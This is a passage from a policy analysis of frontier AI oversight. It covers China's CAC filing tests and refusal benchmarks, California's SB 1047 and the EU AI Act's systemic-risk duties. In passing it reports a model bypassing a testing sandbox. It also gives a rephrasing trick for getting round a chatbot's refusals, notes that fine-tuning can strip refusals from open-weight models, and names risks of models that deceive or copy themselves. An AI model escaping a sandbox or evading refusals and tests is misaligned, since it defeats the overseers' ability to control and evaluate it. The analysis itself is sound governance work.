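The CAC does not publish the questions its officials ask, but the tests a developer must run before applying are public. China's cybersecurity standards committee published an earlier version in February 2024 as TC260-003, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces in English. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the Standardization Administration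 of China's English edition of the standard, lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek among the drafting organisations, so companies that have to pass the tests helped write them.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of the state, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven violate other people's rights, such as through defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter for sensitive services such as medical information.

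From these risks the developer builds three banks of questions, which it must update at least once a month:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
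| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions (850 + 280), and the developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The third bank is meant to stop a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. It has to include harmless questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot block every mention of politics.

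Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on the smallest permitted samples. Human graders find a risk in 62 of 1,000 answers, so 93.8 percent are clean. Software flags 71 of the 1,000 answers it checks, so 92.9 percent are clean. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 percent. Those three results pass, but the chatbot also refuses 21 of 300 harmless questions, or 7 percent, and the limit is 15. It therefore fails the whole test of model outputs, which requires it to meet every mark. The company now has to make the chatbot less cautious, so that it answers at least six more of the harmless questions. In doing so, it can lose at most three correct refusals, since the minimum is 285.

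The standard also covers the training data. A developer may not collect from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and find at least 96 percent acceptable. Software must check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of what it checks must pass. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

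The standard is legally only a recommendation, but its text states that it supports filing and registration, so ignoring it would be a considerable risk for a company. Provincial offices often want more than the minimum, according to *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the 2024 draft. NetEase, a technology company that sells help with compliance, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and reach a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

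The weakness is that developers write the test questions and run the tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody did. A company could also hide the training data it used. CSET, the American research centre that translated the final standard, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete so hard and replace their models so fast. The officials' own testing helps somewhat, because a company can invent a score in a report more easily than it can make an unsafe chatbot give safe answers to an inspector.

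### Testing before launch, at scale

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed the filing for 1,245 generative AI services, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that call a filed model. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month, compared with 37 a month in 2025. It accepted 133 of them in September and October, including three that run on phones.

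China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, and a year later the CAC had accepted 190 models. A state can evidently have officials review many models before release without halting its AI industry. This bears on Guha and colleagues' objection that a licensing agency would take months or years to establish.

The comparison is limited because the CAC already employed people to police online content. Its total is also little guide to how strict the process is, since the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts its model and tries again. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing, but some of the others came from research institutes that may never have applied. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many dangerous or merely awkward products the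 process has stopped.

Even so, the filing of generative models meets most of the conditions for transfer when a frontier developer offers a service to the public. The duty applies to the service without anyone having to state its purpose. An assessor can count refusals and prohibited answers, officials can check the results through their own accounts, and the company cannot launch until they accept the filing. The timing is only partly right, because a model can be stolen or misused inside the company before anyone applies to release it. But the EU's internal control procedure does not give officials this kind of access, and SB 1047 would not have required approval before release.

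The difficulty is that officials look first for prohibited content, according to everyone Bit Wise interviewed. TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to longer-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological and chemical weapons. But it gave no test for any of them, and the draft of the national standard dropped the passage. The final version lists 31 risks without naming these abilities. A recipe for nerve gas would presumably count as "other content prohibited by laws", but a chatbot able to provide one could pass without being asked for it.

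### What a test of dangerous capabilities would need

Adding biological weapons as a thirty-second risk would achieve very little under the present method. The new risk would need at least 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that answered all ten with working instructions and everything else cleanly would score 99 percent and pass easily. An average is reasonable for rude or biased remarks, because each one does limited harm. Each weapons risk needs a separate limit on harmful answers, and that limit may have to be zero.

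The questions would have to change as well. The standard relies on plain questions and answers and does not require red teaming, in which testers try to get around a model's refusals. Bit Wise gives the example of a user who is refused information about the Tiananmen Square protests, then asks for the "false narratives" that foreign media spread about them. Chinese chatbots resist such simple tricks in practice, partly because filters outside the model screen the conversation. A person trying to make a pathogen would probably make more attempts to get around refusals than the test requires.

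Refusals are also a poor measure of ability. A model may be able to explain how to attack a power grid but refuse to do so. Refusals offer some protection while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing. Testers therefore need to know what an open-weight model can do without its refusals. They would have to weaken the refusals themselves, or ask the developer for a version without them, then give the model difficult tasks and have experts grade its answers.

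Some dangerous abilities do not show up in a model's answers to questions. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The testers could not have found this with a bank of questions; they had to give the model tools and an environment and watch what it did.

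Finally, the developer should not know the test in advance. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to train a polite chatbot, but if companies use the same questions for training and testing, the model may score well only because it has learned the answers. Officials would need their own secret tasks, and staff who could judge whether a laboratory protocol works, a skill that people who are good at spotting forbidden political content are unlikely to have.

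The CAC would need little new power for any of this, because it already gets access before launch and can withhold acceptance. It would need better tests and an agreed level of ability above which it refuses a model or demands stronger safeguards. Setting that level is perhaps the hardest part, because a model that can find flaws in software is also useful to the people who repair them.

### Chinese proposals

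In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, The Straits Times reports. A second version, issued a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. It also showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

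The second framework starts to set out a different way to decide which models deserve attention. It sorts AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an account for European readers, notes that the committee was also preparing a national standard for grading AI applications. If the CAC tied its filing to such levels, it could approve the poetry generator quickly and spend the time saved on a frontier model. The committee published a third version of the framework in September 2026.

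Other steps come closer to testing. In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" among the risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July the authorities began building a benchmark for evaluating the safety of models, but the concerns it mentions are data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements). A benchmark for those would improve the present test but would not measure whether a model can do something catastrophic.

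On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of China's economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering models from development to use. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency also offered companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can try products under lighter rules, according to Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Legal scholars have also drafted AI laws, but one draft from Nanjing University would state only principles and leave the details to later regulations. Unless those regulations include tests of what a model can do, a new law could leave the filing process much as it is.

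China has the expertise for such tests, but outside the filing system. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that independently evaluates frontier models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. The CAC could commission such evaluations before launch, since Chinese standards already allow developers to use third-party assessors.

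Outsiders would also learn more if companies published their results. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those had results available by launch day. The companies may have run many more tests in private, and the filing requires them to show some to the state. A foreign government or independent scientist who wants to know whether one of these models can help with a cyberattack usually has to test it after release.

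## A written safety protocol and reasonable care: California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required the developer of a very large model to write down how it would prevent a catastrophe, publish most of the document and follow it. A careless developer could have been taken to court. The bill did not require officials to question a model before its release, as they do with chatbots in China. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it. It covered any company that did business in California, wherever the company trained its models, as Wiener explained in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

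Wiener called the bill "light touch" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from his office. The law firm Covington called it an "expansive" regime on its blog, Inside Global Tech. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill would have required a lot of work from developers while letting them decide how to do most of it.

### Critical harm

Nearly every duty in the bill was about preventing a "critical harm". The text that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 listed four kinds, which counted if a covered model, or a derivative such as a copy or a modified version, caused or "materially enabled" them:

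1. Mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
3. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight. Its conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and had to be of a kind that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.
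4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that harm from expert knowledge pieced together from obscure virology papers would still have counted. The bill also excluded harm to which the model, or the developer's own conduct, had not materially contributed.

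An earlier draft more loosely excluded any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could have used a knife just as easily.

Ordinary fraud, biased hiring and pornographic deepfakes fell outside the definition. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, objected that the bill put speculative misuse ahead of misuse already happening. Wiener replied that California usually handles such problems in separate bills, and that about 30 other AI bills were still before the legislature.

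### Before training

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the risks, including attackers with great expertise and resources, such as a foreign intelligence service. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down fully, which meant stopping its training and every copy the developer controlled.

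The third requirement was a written safety and security protocol. The developer had to set out the protections and procedures that would satisfy its duty of reasonable care, and explain how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests had to account for what other people might later do to the model, such as removing its safeguards or using it to build another model. The developer also had to state in the protocol when it would shut the model down and how it could change the protocol.

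The developer had to state these commitments objectively and in enough detail that an outsider could readily tell whether it had kept them. A promise to "take biosecurity seriously" would fail this requirement, but the developer would probably meet it by promising to have 20 biologists test the model for two weeks and to withhold the model if they obtained workable instructions for a dangerous pathogen.

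Senior staff had to make sure that employees followed the protocol, and the developer had to review it every year. The public would see a redacted version, but the Attorney General could demand the full text. The bill allowed redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information.

Several leading companies already had policies of this kind, but Anthropic noted in its 2024 letter to the governor, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, that some developers had none, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its policy. Anthropic thought that requiring companies to have some protocol and be honest about it would be a major improvement with very little downside.

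### Before use or release

After training a model, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it.

A developer would have had to meet these duties before releasing a model publicly or using it inside the company for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. For example, it would have had to complete the assessment before using a new model to write the company's software.

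The bill then prohibited the developer from using or releasing the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An earlier version had told developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. After checking a dictionary definition of "refrain", the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that the word might only require a company to try its best, so it replaced the word with a clear prohibition.

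But the bill let the developer decide whether the risk was acceptable, without outside approval. The developer had up to 30 days after releasing the model to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance.

### After release

The developer had to repeat the statement every year while the model remained in use, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. In it, the developer had to assess how likely the protocol was to fail to prevent a critical harm even if everyone followed it. The developer also had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year.

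From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, examined the company's internal controls and listed any breaches in a report. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of that report.

The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, starting when it learned of the incident or of facts that made one reasonable to suspect. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of four ways:

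- the model acted on its own, other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped or came out by accident;
- an important technical or administrative control failed;
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

A company whose weights had been stolen could therefore owe a report even if the thief had not yet done anything with them.

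### What reasonable care means

Reasonable care is the usual standard in American negligence law. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide from the bill's sponsors, defines it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. An AI developer could therefore face a negligence claim even without SB 1047.

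The bill did not define the phrase but listed four considerations, all "relevant but not conclusive", for deciding whether a developer had met the standard:

1. The quality of its safety and security protocol.
2. How faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol.
3. How the protocol, and the way the developer carried it out, measured up against those of rivals with similarly powerful models.
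4. How well and how rigorously it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

If a terrorist group made a nerve agent with a model's help and killed hundreds of people, a court would ask whether the developer had tested the model for the ability to help make such weapons, what it did about the results and whether its competitors did more. The developer might not be liable if it had searched hard for the danger and had reasonable grounds to think its safeguards would hold, but it would probably lose if it had skipped a promised test to meet a launch date.

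Reasonable care means weighing the burden of a precaution against its benefit, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047*, and judges and juries ultimately decide what it requires after hearing from experts. It does not require proof that a model is safe, or every possible precaution. The companion phrase, "unreasonable risk", is even less definite. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines it as a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

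### Penalties, before and after harm

For a first violation, the Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For each later violation, the limit was 30 percent. The bill based this cost on average cloud prices at the time of training, so it excluded salaries and data.

If a model's training computation cost $200 million, the developer could be fined up to $20 million for the first violation and up to $60 million for each later one. The first fine would be at most 4 percent of the $500 million in damage that could make a cyberattack a critical harm. But the Attorney General could also recover damages, punitive damages and legal fees, which would matter more than the fine after a catastrophe.

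These large penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft of property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. It did not have to cause a critical harm, although thezvi's short summary of the bill suggests that it did. For instance, if weak security let a thief take the model's weights, the Attorney General could have argued that this was already theft of property.

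Where nobody had come to harm, the consequences depended on who had broken which rule:

| Breach, before anyone comes to harm | Consequence under the final text |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes no protocol, skips its tests or fails to report an incident, without creating an imminent danger | No percentage-based penalty; a court could order it to comply or declare that it had broken the law |
| A developer's violation poses an imminent threat to public safety | Up to 10 percent of training computation cost, then up to 30 percent |
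| A developer unlawfully retaliates against a whistleblower | The existing penalty under California's Labor Code |
| A computing-cluster operator fails to identify a customer | Up to $50,000, then up to $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations |

Before any harm occurred, then, the state's main tool against a careless developer was an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. Anthropic worried that the Attorney General could seek one to enforce any part of the bill. Calvin replied, in effect, that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which is a high bar. Both points can be true, since the Attorney General could have broad power to seek injunctions and still find them hard to get.

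This was a serious weakness in a law meant to prevent disasters. A developer could have gone for years without a protocol, which is about the easiest breach to prove, and paid no fine unless harm or imminent danger followed. Thezvi, who strongly supported the bill, still found it "rather scary" to save serious fines until after large harms.

### Employees and computing clusters

Outsiders often learn about a company's shortcuts from its staff. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies argued in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

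Under SB 1047, developers could not stop employees from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied to models of any size, even if nobody had broken a law. The protection also covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Each developer also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

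Lofgren and Eshoo opposed the bill but supported this part of it. Anthropic thought the protections were too broad and open to abuse, but expected the burden to be manageable.

The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to establish the customer's identity, method of payment and purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these checks each time the customer returned for that much computing power, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. The checks could have helped the state learn about a developer that had told nobody what it was doing, but only if the developer rented its computers.

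### From a safety determination to reasonable care

A stricter version of the bill, from March 2024, would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or would come close to having, a hazardous capability. A developer that could make this determination would have been exempt from most of the duties. Otherwise, it would have had to put safeguards in place before training and try again to make the determination once it could test the finished model.

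| | March 2024 | June 2024, with the Assembly committee's amendments | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The division, under a new five-member board | No division; an existing agency, with a nine-member board |
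| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release, from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026; no certificate needed for release |
| Certification by the developer | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Basis of the largest fines | Development cost, excluding labour | Development cost, excluding labour | Cost of training computation, and only after harm or imminent danger |

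Industry groups called the determination a catch-22, arguing that a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it before determining that it was safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that this misread the bill. A developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. If it could not, as the committee expected in most cases, it could still train the model with safeguards.

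The reply was correct, but it also showed that the determination achieved little before training. By June the bill called the determination a "limited duty exemption", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed it. The committee found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist yet. It also saw little sense in treating very large models as inherently risky and then exempting some of them on the developer's word.

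The August amendments followed talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin explains that "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, because testing often has to change as they learn about the model. The sponsors dropped the Frontier Model Division after complaints about bureaucracy and moved its three main tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, making binding rules for auditors, and issuing nonbinding safety guidance that developers had to consider.

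Anthropic had asked for many of these changes, and considered the amended bill about halfway between its own proposal and the original. It thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but was not certain.

Some of the changes were improvements. For instance, with no division to receive the protocols, the bill required developers to publish them, so rivals and researchers could criticise them too. The loss of the auditor's certificate mattered more than the debate at the time suggested. The June text would have let an accredited outside auditor delay a release from 2028 by refusing to certify the developer's compliance. Under the final text, an auditor could only report a breach, possibly months after the public had started using the model.

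### Arguments over the final bill

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's requirements were vague and impractical, and that developers could be liable for failing to foresee what other people might do with a model. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in April that the word "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions and standards that the bill might be hard to interpret. The sponsors replied that negligence law already held developers to the same standard, with less guidance about what a court would consider.

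The sponsors' reply works well for lawsuits after an accident but less well for the ban on release. Under the ban, a developer would have to decide in advance what chance of an engineered epidemic was reasonable, and no court has settled such a question.

Some people initially feared that the bill would require developers to be able to switch off every copy of an open-weight model, which is impossible once others have downloaded it. The final text limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. Lofgren and Eshoo still thought the bill would push developers towards keeping their models closed. They added that people in California could download a dangerous model released in another state.

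The objection has some merit because the original developer remained responsible for versions that other people modified cheaply. Someone else took over the developer's duties only if they spent more than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and also passed a threshold of computing operations.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee safety under such a rule. It cautiously cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI had also said that its models' behaviour started to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data, so removing an open-weight model's refusals may take very little training.

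The bill did not demand a guarantee, however. A developer could have released the weights of a model that had no dangerous abilities, but would have struggled to justify releasing one that could help build a weapon once someone removed its refusals. A safety law probably shouldn't make that kind of release easy to justify.

The bill exempted any model that cost $100 million or less in computing power to train, so it would have harmed start-ups only indirectly, if large companies had stopped publishing models that start-ups build on. Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the few companies covered would gain influence over the rules and use it to protect themselves. The bill partly addressed this concern by reserving a board seat for the open-source community and barring members with a financial interest in a regulated company.

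Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety an unsolved technical problem and argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were significantly underdeveloped. Wiener pointed to a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and to testing commitments that companies had made at a summit in Seoul. He added that legislators would never legislate if they waited for complete clarity.

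Anthropic agreed that methods for reducing risk often resembled research problems, but thought this was also a reason to make companies invest in the research. It suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, which would be about now. That timetable looks optimistic given the state of AI evaluation that Bommasani and colleagues described in 2025. Wiener was still right that a law can require a company to run and record the best tests available, but the law cannot ensure that a model that passes them is safe.

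In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter opposing the bill, OpenAI argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. On federal action, Wiener answered that Congress, apart from its TikTok ban, had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

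### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, according to FastDemocracy, a legislative tracking site, and the Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or made critical decisions, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Judging systems by their use is close to the EU's approach to high-risk systems, and likewise overlooks the danger of a chatbot that is good at hacking.

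Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He raised no objection to reasonable care as a standard. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, but did not explain what evidence would have been enough. Wiener responded that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported.

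### Reasonable care without an accepted standard

When a patient sues a surgeon, other surgeons can testify about what a competent one would have done. An expert witness in a case about a frontier model would have much less established practice to draw on, because developers have not agreed on how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, let alone on how much help is unacceptable.

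Suppose a developer gives people with no scientific training a written exam on producing a dangerous virus. Those who use only a search engine score 30 percent on average, and those who also use the model score 45 percent. One expert might find the difference alarming, while another might object that passing an exam doesn't show that someone could grow a virus in a laboratory. A judge asked to stop the release would have no accepted threshold to apply. But if the developer had promised in its protocol to withhold any model that raised the average score above 40 percent, the judge could see that releasing this one would break that promise.

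The duty to write and follow a safety protocol works well for frontier models. Every developer can write one, the duty starts before training, and an auditor can compare the company's promises with its records. The duty lacks only a proper penalty for a breach that has not yet endangered anyone, and a legislature could easily add one.

The general duty of reasonable care works only partly for frontier models. It applies to the developer, and early enough, but before an accident an assessor could identify only extreme breaches, such as running no tests. In less obvious cases, the developer would decide for itself what was reasonable and find out whether a court agreed only after people had been hurt.

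The bill's third consideration, comparison with other developers, is of limited help. Only a handful of companies train comparable models, so if all of them had weak protocols, a weak one would look normal. The first company to build a model with a new dangerous ability would have no other company to compare itself with. A court could still find the whole industry careless, since the comparison was not conclusive. Publishing the protocols might also raise standards, because one company's good protocol would make the others' look worse.

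Courts normally decide what reasonable care means case by case, and the standard for a mechanic repairing brakes becomes clear after enough accidents. Engineered epidemics would be too harmful to learn from in this way, so the standard for AI developers would have to come from incident reports, audits and the agency's guidance. SB 1047 did not require the first guidance until January 2027.

A duty of reasonable care can cover dangers that a list of required tests leaves out. If the law required only the tests, a company that had passed them all would have no further legal reason to look for trouble. Under a duty of reasonable care, it would also have to deal with a danger that its own engineers had noticed but the legislature had not foreseen. The duty is most useful as a supplement to specific commitments that the state can enforce before release, provided that someone other than the developer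 can reject a protocol whose commitments are too weak.

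## What frontier developers owe today: the EU's systemic-risk duties and California's SB 53

The EU and California now rely mainly on a safety framework, which the frontier developer writes itself and then has to follow. Neither applied its earlier approach to frontier developers. A company can release a general-purpose model in the EU without a conformity assessment, CE mark or notified body, and California never enacted SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

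CSIS compared nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals from the EU, American states and industry. All nine called for a safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. This agreement is weaker evidence for the design than it seems, because many of the same people worked on several of the drafts. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the report that California's governor requested and vice-chaired a group that worked on the EU's Code of Practice. Much of the idea also came from the industry, since the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, according to the findings in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

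### Articles 52, 53 and 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act classifies the most capable models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but if the Commission is not convinced, the duties apply in full.

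Article 53 covers providers of all general-purpose models, with exceptions for some open-source ones. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation resembles the technical file for a CV-screening tool, except that the provider does not have to show that the model is fit for a particular purpose.

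Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

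The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. For high-risk systems, the EU left such details to harmonised standards, most of which are still missing. For general-purpose models, it used a code of practice, which 13 independent experts drew up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They finished in July 2025, less than a year after starting. They were faster than the standards bodies, probably because the Code lets each company define many of its own tests and limits.

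The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice, from framework to incident report

The commitment to have a safety framework comes from the Code's Safety and Security chapter; the AI Act itself does not require one. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models.

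A company that has signed the Code and is about to train a model well above the threshold must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The framework must cover how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, who is responsible for them, and when during development it will run quick extra tests. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

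The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. American state laws leave out manipulation and fundamental rights.

For each risk, the company then defines tiers by what a model can do. For biological weapons, the lowest tier might cover models that offer no more help than a textbook, the next those that save a trained biologist time, and the highest those that can guide a novice through the whole process. The company states which safeguards each tier requires. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present abilities. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its current models.

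The provider chooses where each tier begins and how much risk it will accept. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

Before release, the company writes a model report that describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and justifies the decision to proceed. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For instance, a company might write that its justification depends on nobody having found a reliable way around the model's refusals. The company normally submits the report to the AI Office by the day of release. If it has good reasons for a delay, it can submit an interim version and has up to 15 more business days for the rest. It does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model, which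 is the main difference from the Chinese filing process.

The company must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model. CSIS explains that the Code lets the company skip this step if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if the company cannot find adequate experts. Industry objected that even this limited requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

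After release, the company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Code sets a general standard for all of this work. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. METR (2025), an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template for a framework based on the Code and SB 53. The template quotes the Code's definition of the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", so a company that only copied its competitors would fall short of the Code's wording.

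### Signatories and companies that refused

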